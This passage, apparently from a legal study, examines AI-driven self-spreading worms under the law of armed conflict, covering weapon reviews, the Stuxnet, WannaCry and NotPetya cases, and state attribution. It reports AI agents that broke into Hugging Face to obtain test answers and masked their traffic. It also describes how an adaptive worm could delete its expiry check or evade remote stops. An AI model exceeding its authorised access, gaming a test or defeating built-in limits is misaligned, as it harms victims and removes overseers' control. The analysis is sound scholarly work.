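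States agree that autonomous weapons must comply with the law of armed conflict, but Jensen finds no agreement on how much human control this requires. Greece and Germany have supported the view that the law requires some human control. Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make the judgements the law requires, and that militaries must design their AI systems to allow this.

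Jensen also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who raises the practical objection that a system that learns from labelled examples needs precise labels, while the law deliberately leaves words like "excessive" vague. Jensen regards this as a technical obstacle, not a legal ban, but accepts that a state is not allowed to use a system that cannot do the proportionality analysis.

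Jensen's reading is plausible, since Article 57 does not mention human judgement, but it is of limited help to someone using an adaptive worm. A model might work out from a computer's files whether the computer is military. Proportionality, however, depends on facts that may not be stored there, such as how much the target matters to the campaign and whether a hospital relies on a neighbouring server. It also depends on what the other copies are doing. If 100 isolated copies each decide that damaging one civilian machine is acceptable, the attack damages 100 machines, and no copy has assessed whether that total is excessive. To account for the total, the copies must share a running count of the damage, or a person must set a limit for all of them beforehand.

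Jensen says that autonomous systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, but also notes that some weapons, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled after launch. A state that compared its worm to a shell would have a weak argument, because a shell lands within minutes near a place somebody chose, while a worm may keep choosing new targets for weeks.

### Who plans or decides when the agent decides?

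The duties to verify targets, choose means and refrain from excessive attacks fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An AI agent that picks a computer and breaks into it makes a decision in the everyday sense, but it cannot owe a legal duty. Jensen argues that this leaves no gap, because the phrase covers commanders at every level who use the system as well as those who develop, review and approve it. During the Protocol's negotiation, some delegations, including Switzerland's, complained that the wording might burden junior officers too heavily, but a large majority wanted one provision to cover every situation.

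Jensen supports this reading with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot in bad weather bombs a target without seeing it. The pilot trusts the staff who selected and checked the target, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and so shares control over the attack with many other people.

The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not see the target if other people have approved that particular target before the flight, as they had in Ekelhof's case. With an adaptive worm, perhaps nobody has approved the target. People did decide where to release the worm, what to instruct it to do, which limits to set and how long to let it run. They should therefore have to justify everything they could reasonably expect the worm to do within those limits, including possible damage to machines they had never heard of.

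According to the Tallinn experts, an operator who realises during an attack that it will cause excessive harm must end it, and others who learn that a target may be protected must take appropriate steps. These duties matter most when nobody ordered the release. If an army's monitoring agent starts damaging computers without orders, nobody has planned an attack, so at first nobody has a duty to verify targets. Once an officer knows about the damage and lets it continue, that officer has arguably decided on an attack, though whether a commander is also criminally responsible is a separate question.

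### Can limits built into the worm be trusted?

An attacker who cannot name the targets can still try to limit what the worm can do. There are four obvious ways to do this, but an agent that changes its methods as it goes may defeat any of them.

| Precaution | What it limits | How an adaptive worm might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | How long the worm runs | The agent deletes the check while rewriting its code |
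| Target list | Which machines it may damage | It misidentifies a machine, or crashes an unlisted one while passing through |
| Network limit | Where it can spread | It finds a forgotten connection or a password that works elsewhere |
| Remote stop | How long it runs after people notice a problem | Copies lose contact and continue with a local model |

An agent could do any of this without being hostile to its user. If it is trying to reach more machines, it may treat a limit as another fault to repair.

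An expiry date limits how long a worm spreads but not how many victims it reaches, and a fast worm can do a lot of damage in a short time. A limit on generations is more useful for judging proportionality. In the example above, stopping after three generations instead of seven reduces the expected total from about 130 machines to 9. But each copy has to pass the count to the next, and an agent that reinstalls itself after a failure might restart the count at zero.

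A list of permitted targets comes closest to meeting the duty of verification, because people can check every entry before the release. But it removes much of an adaptive worm's advantage, which is finding targets nobody knew about. A list of forbidden targets preserves more of that advantage but offers less protection, since no planner can list every clinic.

Confining the worm to a particular network caps the harm. If the worm can reach only 40 civilian machines, it hardly matters whether R is 2 or 5. But copies can keep trying, as those of Guan and colleagues' worm did. If a barrier stops 99% of attempts to leave the network and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%.

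An attacker cannot remotely stop copies that no longer need their operator. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that defenders can still cut off the worm's routes by isolating machines, revoking passwords, dividing up the network and installing patches. The attacker usually cannot do these things on the enemy's network, so it cannot count on them as its own precautions.

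A safer design would make every copy stop unless it received new permission every few hours, so that losing contact would end the attack. This works best if the state also keeps the model on its own servers, because a copy that carries its own model might remove the requirement.

Article 57 may not oblige a state to use this design if depending on a connection would reduce its military advantage. But if the state leaves out a remote stop for this reason, its proportionality assessment must include the additional spread it should expect. The attack may then be proportionate only with a remote stop, even if Article 57 does not itself require one.

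### Who has to review a new weapon?

States can examine many of these problems before they have a target in mind. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, the weapons-law specialists Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland count 174 states bound by this article. Each state decides for itself what counts as a weapon, and only a few of those that carry out reviews, including Britain and Australia, have publicly confirmed that their reviews cover cyber capabilities.

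The Tallinn experts agreed that customary law requires every state to make sure its cyber means of warfare comply with the law of armed conflict, but they could not agree on whether Article 36 is itself customary law. Most of them thought a state could meet this requirement without a formal review, for example by consulting a legal adviser at the right level of command. No state has to publish its reviews, and one state's conclusion does not bind another.

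The United States has not joined the Protocol but has its own review policies. As the Lieber Institute panel noted, Pentagon policy requires a legal review before the department acquires a cyber weapon, though the department does not regard every cyber capability as a weapon. A separate directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to confirm that a system meets seven criteria before formal development begins. Väljataga and Liivoja say the drafters of the original directive deliberately left out cyber capabilities, partly for lack of time.

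Margulies describes the threshold for passing a review as low, since a state need only find some lawful use of the weapon.

### What can a review mean if the weapon keeps changing?

The Tallinn experts say that any significant change to a weapon requires a new review, while minor changes such as debugging do not. Tattersall and Copeland apply this to autonomous code. If a state updates how its malware breaks in, but the malware still has the same effect on the same target network, the state may not consider it new. If the state changes how the malware spreads, how it does harm or what it is meant to hit, the malware needs further review.

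An adaptive worm may change how it spreads at every machine. Lawyers cannot review each change during the attack, and they would learn little about what the worm might do later by reviewing only its original files. As with the ban on indiscriminate weapons, they have to examine the whole system. Tattersall and Copeland argue that a review should focus on whether the effects are predictable, even if nobody can predict exactly how the code will cause them.

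They also think that autonomy removes an assumption on which ordinary reviews rely. A lawyer who reviews a rifle can presume that a trained soldier will use it lawfully. If code carries out part of the targeting decision, the review has to test whether the code can apply the rules on targeting. They propose five stages of testing:

1. Examine the relevant code and the data used to train the system.
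2. Run it on a simulated copy of the target.
3. Run it on a larger simulated network with other systems present.
4. Add a scale model of the physical equipment.
5. Where possible, test parts of it in live conditions, probably without the component that does the damage.

A failure at any stage would send the system back for changes or lead to restrictions on its use. Systems that keep learning would need monitoring and perhaps repeated reviews. Tattersall and Copeland leave it to states to decide how much a system must change before it needs another review. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, suggest that states could draw on their experience with evolving cyber weapons to make that decision.

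Laboratory tests of cyber weapons can be checked against little evidence from real use, because most of these weapons are built for a single operation and may never send back data. For an adaptive worm, the most important unknown may be R, the average number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect, on the enemy's network. A test network gives a reliable estimate of R only if it resembles that network.

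In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), Jeffrey Biller predicts that legal review will move towards the design stage because AI-enabled operations will become too fast for lawyers to approve each target. States would instead train systems in the law, build in constraints, test them and approve broad categories of capability. Responsibility would shift from individual operators towards commanders and designers. To train and constrain their systems, states might have to settle, at least internally, legal questions they have avoided answering in public.

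This shift makes sense for checks on whether a worm stays within its limits, because those checks take time and specialist equipment, but it cannot replace the judgement on proportionality. A designer may be able to show that a worm will probably damage no more than 20 civilian computers, but whether 20 is excessive depends on the military advantage, which may be large on the night of an invasion and negligible a week later. Someone still has to compare the two when deciding to release the worm, and again if the situation changes while it is running.

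## How have states treated worms that spread beyond their targets?

The three best-known worms that spread further than they should have are Stuxnet, found in 2010, and WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread in 2017. None of them used an AI model, but official reactions to them are the best evidence of how states apply the law to code that is hard to contain. Governments strongly condemned WannaCry and NotPetya but hardly ever named a legal rule that the worms had broken.

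### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's target was Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. Kaminska and colleagues describe two versions. For the first, the attackers recruited a mole who visited the plant several times, learned how its systems were set up and supplied the code on an infected USB drive. For the second, they infected the computers of five companies that worked for the plant. The worm then spread to those companies' other customers, probably on removable drives, and ended up on more than 100,000 computers worldwide.

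The worm did not cause damage everywhere it spread, because the built-in check described earlier looked for a particular controller and a frequency range of 807 to 1,210 hertz. The oil company Chevron, for example, found the worm on its network but suffered no damage. Engineers who took the code apart also found that each infected USB drive would infect no more than three computers, and that the worm would stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Kaminska and colleagues add that the attackers could probably have deleted it from machines outside the plant and chose not to.

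Outside analysts estimate that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Jensen (2013), in *Cyber Attacks*, knew of no reports of other damage. He traces the public case against the United States and Israel to June 2012 reports in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Neither government has officially accepted responsibility, and nobody faced sanctions or charges for releasing the worm. The United States did prosecute James Cartwright, a retired general, who pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators looking into how journalists had learned of the operation.

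Iran acknowledged trouble with some centrifuges but did not publicly treat Stuxnet as an armed attack. Jensen argues that the worm's unintended spread at least raises the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. On his reading, a commander must keep monitoring a cyber tool, even at the risk of discovery, and be ready to adjust the operation. That duty applies only in an armed conflict, and the Tallinn experts could not agree whether Stuxnet had started one.

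### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in Windows file sharing. According to press reports, the US National Security Agency had developed the tool. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it a month before the outbreak. On each unpatched computer, the worm encrypted the files, demanded $300 in bitcoin and scanned the local network and random internet addresses for other computers to infect.

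WannaCry stopped largely by luck. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. On the first afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address and registered it, without realising at first that this would disable the worm. Europol, the EU's police agency, still counted at least 200,000 victims in 150 countries. In England, the worm disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

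In December 2017 the United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry worm, and North Korea denied responsibility. American officials called the worm reckless, and Britain called its use indiscriminate. Britain also said that international law applies online as it does offline, but neither government named a rule that North Korea had broken. US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in September 2018, and the Treasury imposed sanctions on him and the company he worked for. The EU sanctioned the same company in July 2020.

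The two governments may have had trouble finding a rule to cite. WannaCry had no known link to any fighting, so the ban on indiscriminate attacks did not apply. The rule against intervention also fits poorly, because the attackers used the worm to demand ransom from hospitals and businesses, not to change any government's policy. Sovereignty is the clearest candidate, since the worm disabled computers on other states' territory. But Britain, one of the countries that suffered most, does not accept sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate.

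### NotPetya

NotPetya struck about six weeks later, on 27 June 2017. According to Kaminska and colleagues, the attackers stole the login details of an administrator at M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine, and hid a backdoor in the program's updates. Many organisations that filed taxes or did business in Ukraine, including multinational companies, used the program.

Once inside a network, NotPetya extracted passwords from computers' memory with a modified version of the tool Mimikatz and used them to log in to other machines. It also carried EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry had used. Installing the patch against WannaCry was not enough, because NotPetya could log in to a patched computer with a password stolen from an unpatched one. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but its encryption was irreversible. The main limit on its spread was that it moved through trusted connections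 within and between organisations and, unlike WannaCry, did not search the open internet.

The NotPetya worm stopped cash machines in Kyiv and forced staff at Chernobyl to monitor radiation by hand, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017’s biggest cybersecurity incidents*. The shipping company Maersk lost 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) puts Maersk's loss at $300 million, with ports closed worldwide. In a 2018 briefing published by The American Presidency Project, US officials said the worm had disrupted medicine production and left several American hospitals unable to create electronic records for more than a week.

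Sources disagree about where most of the harm occurred. Axios, citing the security company ESET, says Ukraine suffered 80% of the damage, while Kaminska and colleagues say most of it occurred elsewhere. PortSwigger describes ESET's figure as a share of infections, which would explain the difference. Most of the infected computers could have been in Ukraine even if multinational companies had the largest financial losses.

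Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. The United States and Britain also blamed Russia on 15 February 2018, and other governments joined them. The Russian embassy in London replied that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The United States announced sanctions in March 2018, and the EU sanctioned a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in July 2020. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over NotPetya and other operations. Neither Russia nor North Korea has handed over any of the people accused. Some companies hit by NotPetya sued insurers that refused to pay.

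### Did any government name the rule that Russia had broken?

The White House statement on NotPetya, quoted in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018), came close to a legal argument. It described the worm as part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilise Ukraine and as proof of Russia's involvement in "the ongoing conflict". A lawyer would also begin by showing that an armed conflict existed and that the worm was connected with it. But the White House promised unspecified "international consequences" without saying which obligation Russia had violated.

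In the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, the minister Lord Ahmad accused Russia of "a continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty". Britain probably did not mean this as a legal claim, though it would sound like one from most governments, because three months later its attorney general publicly denied that sovereignty by itself creates a specific prohibition. British officials also declared "a new era of warfare", according to Meyer's *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018), but they did not invoke any rule of the law on warfare. The Australian Government condemned the "grave risks" to the global economy and to people's safety.

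Britain went further later in 2018, when its government said in *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* that the GRU had carried out a series of operations "in flagrant violation of international law". The list included NotPetya, the theft of athletes' medical files and of documents from the US Democratic Party, and BadRabbit, ransomware that had hit the Kyiv metro, Odesa airport and Russia's central bank. Kaminska and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no state had formally stated that NotPetya violated any principle of international law. That claim is too sweeping given the British statement, but the statement covers so many different operations that it is unclear which rule Britain thought each had broken.

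| Statement | Main criticism of the operation | Rule named |
|---|---|---|
| White House, February 2018 | "reckless and indiscriminate" | None |
| Britain, February 2018 | "indiscriminate design", "reckless release" | None, unless sovereignty counts |
| Australia, February 2018 | "grave risks" | None |
| Britain, later in 2018 | Violation of international law, along with other GRU operations | None |

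Tom Bossert, then the US president's homeland security adviser, came closest to naming one. He said that malware spreading recklessly and without bounds "violates every standard and expectation of proportionality and discrimination". Proportionality and discrimination (also called distinction) are principles of the law of armed conflict. But Bossert called them standards and expectations, and Kaminska and colleagues class his remark as unofficial.

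A government could have made a legal case against NotPetya under the law of armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine were in an armed conflict, and the White House had already linked the worm to it. The hard part would have been showing that NotPetya was an attack in the legal sense. It left computers unusable until someone rebuilt their software, and both the Tallinn experts and states are divided over whether that counts as damage. Kaminska and colleagues place the worm outside the law of armed conflict because it stayed below the threshold of the use of force. That reasoning is questionable, because once two states are at war, an operation well below that threshold can be an attack.

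The British and American statements also emphasized the worm's spread to other countries, but its effects on Ukrainians raise a separate legal problem. Britain identified the primary targets as Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, which are largely civilian. A worm that enters through tax software will infect bakeries and law firms as well as ministries. Ukrainian civilians have the same protection from indiscriminate attacks as Danish shipping companies, so if NotPetya was an attack, it would probably have been unlawful even if it had never left Ukraine.

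Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, malware disabled modems on Viasat's satellite network. The operation cut off nearly 9,000 subscribers of one French provider and the remote monitoring of more than 5,800 German wind turbines. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, calls it a clear violation of the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks. This is the kind of claim that was missing in 2018, but Zavorotko writes in a personal capacity and does not describe the malware as a worm.

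### Why is condemnation weak evidence of the law?

Customary law differs from habit because states believe they have a legal duty to follow it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments regularly send condolences when a foreign leader dies, for example, but none of them thinks the law requires it.

A government that says "Russia violated the ban on indiscriminate attacks" reveals what it believes the law to be. If it says only that Russia was reckless, it may mean that Russia broke the law, ignored a voluntary norm or behaved badly. The sanctions and criminal charges do not indicate which it meant, because a state may refuse to do business with foreign officials, or prosecute them under its own statutes, without first showing that their government broke international law. The EU states in its rules on cyber sanctions that listing a person or organisation is different from holding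 a foreign state responsible.

States' silence is also hard to interpret. No government is known to have made a legal claim over the computers that Stuxnet infected outside Iran. This is consistent with the Tallinn experts' view that a worm like Stuxnet may lawfully spread if it damages only its target. But the UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that failing to react can show acceptance of a rule only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. Governments had little reason to complain about a worm that had done their citizens no damage and that no state admitted making.

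Additional Protocol I, which both Russia and Ukraine have joined, already bans indiscriminate attacks. These cases could have shown whether states think the ban covers a worm that destroys data and leaves the hardware intact, but the statements about NotPetya offer only a hint. Several governments saw the spread of destructive code beyond its target as a wrong in itself, and two of them called it "indiscriminate", a word with a precise legal meaning. If they later make the same complaint in legal terms, these early statements will look more important.

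### What do states say about the law in general?

Official positions are better evidence than condemnations because governments write them to explain the law. Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), says lawyers have not settled how much weight such positions carry, but the positions count at least as *opinio juris* and as an aid to interpreting treaties. According to Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, only 37 states had published one by October 2026. The EU told a UN meeting the same year that more than 100 had, but it was also counting states covered by joint positions, such as those of the EU and the African Union, which tend to be less specific than national ones.

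Few national positions deal directly with self-spreading code. Germany and the US Department of Defense, as discussed earlier, both treat malware that spreads harm uncontrollably through civilian systems as unlawful. Many more governments have addressed how the law treats data, which decides whether the ban would cover something like NotPetya. In lecture slides, Schmitt (2024) quotes Denmark as saying that data is generally not an object and Costa Rica as saying that civilian data is a civilian object. Germany includes harmful effects on stored information in its definition of an attack. France treats data as an object but focuses on content. Deleting the pension records in the earlier example would therefore clearly be an attack under Costa Rica's position, but probably not under Denmark's.

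Ukraine's defence ministry has been drafting a Green Paper under which a cyber operation counts as an attack only if it causes injury, physical damage or a loss of function serious enough to need new parts. The definition is surprisingly narrow for the country that suffered most of NotPetya's infections. If the affected computers needed only new software, NotPetya would not have been an attack. Zavorotko nevertheless thinks the 2023 operation against the mobile operator Kyivstar, which cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days, can plausibly be treated as one.

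Schmitt proposes that states could avoid the dispute by promising, as a matter of policy, not to interfere with essential civilian functions such as banking, whatever they think the law requires. Such a promise would be useful against worms because it would protect the service whether the code broke a component, erased a disk or merely overloaded a server. It would still need a provision for accidents, since a state can keep a promise not to target banks and still release a worm that reaches them.

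The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a firmer line than most governments. In a 2019 position paper, it argued that cyber tools are not necessarily indiscriminate, and that those that spread by themselves through widely used systems do so because their makers designed them to. This was a fair reply to anyone who claimed that an older worm had spread by accident. It works less well for a release nobody ordered, because an AI agent could start copying itself without anyone having designed it to.

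The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem that would mark the computers of protected medical units, as the red cross marks an ambulance. Liivoja reports that NATO's cyber centre tested it in a 2025 exercise and that a new phase began in July 2026. An adaptive worm could in principle check each machine for the emblem and leave if it found one, which is much easier than working out from the files whether the machine belongs to a hospital. But the emblem will not cover every clinic, and a commander would have to make sure that the agent could not find a reason to ignore it.

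Most states have not explained in detail how the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations. In the Lieber Institute's look ahead to 2026, Biller found that governments keep affirming that it applies but decline to say how distinction, proportionality and precautions work there. Russia and China accept only that international law applies in general. Biller thinks states are protecting their freedom to act, because a government that defined "attack" broadly to condemn an enemy's worm would have to apply the same definition to its own. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise concludes that after more than a decade of talks a common understanding "remains elusive".

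### What has the United Nations agreed?

In 2015, a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which are the UN's main achievement in this area. Under one of them, states should not "intentionally" damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations. This covers a worm sent to shut down a power grid. It is much less clear that it covers a worm sent to a defence ministry that shuts down a power grid on the way, and self-spreading code usually causes harm through this kind of unintended damage.

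In January 2020, Switzerland warned that states had recently used cyber tools "at random" and caused unintended harm, according to Kaminska and colleagues. Two early drafts of a UN report listed increasing automation and autonomy as a concern, and Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported keeping the reference. The final report of March 2021 omitted it because the report required consensus, and the concern appeared only in a summary by the chair.

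Other bodies have proposed non-binding wording that fits worms better. The Paris Call, a declaration launched in 2018, refers to malicious activities in peacetime that threaten "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm". The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group, proposed a norm against states or anyone else commandeering the public's computers for botnets or similar purposes. An adaptive worm that runs its model on a university's GPUs would break that norm even if it damaged nothing.

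The next working group finished in July 2025, and accounts of its final report differ. Biller writes that the report reaffirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to cyberspace, but only during armed conflicts, and warned against invoking that law in ways that might legitimise war. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states, told the group's successor that it regretted that the report "did not retain explicit language" on this body of law. The EU complained that the report also omitted a 2024 resolution of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Conference. Biller and Switzerland could both be right if the report endorsed earlier UN texts that mention the law but made no statement of its own.

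The agenda of that successor, the Global Mechanism, includes possible gaps in the law and new binding obligations. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records wide disagreement among members. The Swiss-led group wants the forum to apply the existing rules to realistic scenarios, such as operations against hospitals and water systems. The EU considers existing international law "fit for purpose". The Pacific Islands Forum warned against moving too quickly towards new obligations because many countries still lack enough lawyers to take part in the discussion. A treaty on self-spreading code therefore seems a long way off, though discussing a scenario that involved a worm could help.

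### Would a peacetime norm help?

Kaminska and colleagues propose a voluntary norm under which states would design their peacetime operations not to inflict damage indiscriminately. A state would review each operation before launching it. If the code were later discovered, outsiders could analyze it and judge whether its makers had followed the norm. Kaminska and colleagues test this approach on two known worms.

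| | NotPetya | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| How it got in | Through accounting software that thousands of organisations used | On a USB drive at one plant, later through five contractors |
| How it moved | With stolen passwords and EternalBlue, to every machine it could reach | Through trusted networks, using several flaws |
| What it damaged | Every machine it infected | Only equipment that matched a precise description |

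Stuxnet meets the norm, but NotPetya does not. The norm's advantages are that it applies in peacetime, covers the destruction of data, and lets other states judge an operation from its code, without access to secret orders. The governments that condemned NotPetya could also have cited the norm to make a more specific charge than "reckless".

The norm's most serious flaw is that it does not require the target to be legitimate. Kaminska and colleagues deliberately leave out the distinction between lawful and unlawful targets and require only that the code select a particular system before doing damage. A worm that destroyed only hospital scanners would meet this requirement if it identified them accurately. Stuxnet meets it too, though many lawyers think the operation was an illegal use of force. The norm would have to work alongside a ban on certain targets, like the one on critical infrastructure.

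It is also unclear whether the norm prohibits spread that does no damage. Kaminska and colleagues say that indiscriminate spread through negligence is a breach, yet they conclude that Stuxnet, which infected more than 100,000 computers, most likely by mistake, did not breach the norm. Presumably they mean the spread of damage rather than of code. If so, the norm would not prohibit a state from taking over thousands of foreign computers, as long as it damaged none of them.

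The proposal hardly considers adaptive worms, whose behaviour is harder to establish from a captured copy. In 2021 Kaminska and colleagues called the debate about AI in cyber attacks "relatively overhyped", because existing automation was good enough for most attackers. Experiments in 2026 have made that judgement out of date. Investigators could establish what Stuxnet would do because its conditions were in the code, but a copy of an adaptive worm might contain only a general-purpose model and a prompt. A prompt to destroy everything in reach would be revealing, but a prompt to damage only military systems would not show how often the model got this wrong. If the state kept the model on its own servers, investigators might never see it. To cover such worms, the norm would have to require states to record their tests and share the records, which few would do for a secret operation.

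### How have governments reacted to the AI intrusions of 2026?

No government is publicly known to have accused another state of breaking international law over the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Switzerland, the Pacific Islands Forum, the EU and Australia delivered four joint statements on international law at the Global Mechanism in 2026, none of which mentions AI agents. Australia had the most obvious reason to raise the matter with the United States, since an American company's agent had reached its non-public information. It disclosed the incident but, as far as is known, made no claim.

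This restraint makes sense because no state is known to have directed the agents, but it means the incidents add almost nothing to customary international law. States have not said whether they would hold another country responsible for a release from its territory that it did not order.

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Hendrix (2026) interviewed two researchers outside government about the international side of the incident for *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. Graham Webster of Stanford University pointed out that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the break-in with American models, but the models' built-in safeguards against hacking got in the way. The staff switched to Chinese open-weight models, which they could run themselves. Webster thought China and the United States had a common interest in stopping criminals from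 misusing such models, and he mentioned a new channel on AI between the two governments, about which little is public. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the two governments to agree on controls only after a much more damaging incident forced them to.

The next edition of the Tallinn Manual could address some of these questions before states do. CCDCOE launched the Tallinn Manual 3.0 project in 2021 and invited experts around the world to suggest changes to the rules and commentary in light of state practice. Two specialists contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes in June 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025), and Just Security still described the project as ongoing in August 2026. The experts' published conclusions on self-spreading code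 predate WannaCry, NotPetya and any worm that could select its own method of entry.

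## When does a state answer for what an AI agent released?

A state can be responsible for a release either because the release counts as its own act or because it failed in a duty to stop someone else's. Both cases first require technical attribution, which means finding out which system, person or group carried out the operation. Legal attribution is the separate step of treating their conduct as the act of a state. Investigators may trace a worm to a particular hacker without knowing whether any government is responsible for what that hacker did. There may also be cases where a government is clearly responsible for everything its intelligence service does, but nobody can prove that the service released the worm.

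### Who was behind it?

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events, and its AI tools reconstructed the timeline in hours. Hugging Face knew how the intruder had got in and which credentials it had touched. But it did not know whose agent it was, or whether the agent ran on a company's hosted model with the safeguards bypassed or on an open-weight model. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

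*What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that OpenAI's staff found evidence of the attack's origin in their own system logs and told Hugging Face on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had reported a crime to the FBI. In *The five-day gap*, the legal technology analyst Cameron calls this a failure of attribution. Hugging Face's chief executive had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated, but only the laboratory could confirm it.

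Investigators usually look at an attacker's methods, infrastructure and apparent purpose. None of these would have led them reliably to OpenAI. The agents seemed to be using a security-research harness, and they worked from short-lived sandboxes and public web services. OpenAI later found that they had also relayed outgoing traffic through somebody else's account, so anyone tracing it might have ended up at the account's innocent owner. Few investigators would have guessed that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

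If the model had been open-weight, there might have been no developer to come forward. Suppose a worm carries such a model and runs it on the machines it infects. Investigators could find the files and recognise the model as Qwen, but anyone can download Qwen. The worm writes new attack code for each machine, so investigators have less of a personal style to compare with earlier operations. The prompt might contain clues about its author, but the author might have planted false ones. Investigators would have to trace the infections back to the first machine and then rely on informants, intercepted messages or a suspect's mistakes.

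The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya without a confession, but took between seven and eight months to do so in each case. Victims have to make decisions much sooner. Cameron points out that companies may have to notify clients, insurers and regulators while someone else has the facts needed to classify the incident. A government in the same position might not know whether it faced a crime, an enemy operation or a laboratory accident.

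Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state that mistakenly takes countermeasures against an innocent country may be breaking the law. There is no agreed standard of proof. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes technical attribution as a process of judgement that cannot produce certainty, and notes that some lawyers would accept a "preponderance of evidence", meaning the accusation is more likely true than not. No international body investigates such cases, although there are proposals for one.

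### When is a release the act of a state?

The rules on legal attribution are in the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept much of their content as customary law. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the breach and repair the harm. The injured state does not have to prove intent or carelessness unless the broken rule requires such proof, as the ban on intervention does.

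Four of the articles matter most for AI agents:

| Article | Whose conduct counts | What connects it to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as an army or intelligence service | They are part of the state, or depend on it completely |
| 5 | Bodies outside the state's structure that exercise public authority | National law gives them that authority, and they are using it |
| 8 | Private persons and groups | They act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control |
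| 11 | Private persons and groups with no such link at the time | The state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own |

In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, Samuli Haataja applies these articles to autonomous cyber tools and concludes that autonomy makes almost no difference to how they apply. The articles attribute people's conduct to states, and there are always people behind the tool.

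Article 4 covers most state releases. A military cyber unit is a state organ, so if it sends a worm into an enemy's fuel depots, the conduct of the staff who bought, programmed and launched the worm is the conduct of the state. This is true whatever their rank and whether the worm is meant for attack or defence.

Article 5 prevents a state from escaping responsibility by giving public work to a private company. Haataja imagines a state that authorises a company to carry out an offensive operation. The company's autonomous tool does more damage than intended and spreads to other countries. The state would be responsible for that damage too, unless the company had added a ransomware feature to make money for itself. A firm that tests its models for its own purposes exercises no public authority, so article 5 would not make the United States responsible for OpenAI's tests.

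Article 8 will probably cause the most disputes, because governments often work with hackers they do not employ. One way to meet its test is to show that the state had "effective control" of the particular operation. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had trained, financed and supplied a rebel force but was not responsible for everything the rebels did. The Tallinn experts similarly thought that giving a group malware is not enough. So if a state gives a gang an open-weight model, a harness and some encouragement, the law does not treat the state as having released the gang's worm.

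Effective control is a stricter test than "overall control", which can make a state a party to an armed conflict through a group of hackers. So a state might be at war because of what such a group does, but still not be responsible for a particular worm the group releases.

A state that gives instructions is easier to hold responsible, though it is unclear how specific the instructions must be. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, the Court required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred. James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the articles, thought that open-ended instructions could also cover acts incidental to the task. Crawford's reading makes more sense for adaptive worms. A state that tells hackers to disable a ministry by any route they can find has deliberately left the choice of route to them, and should not avoid responsibility by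 doing so.

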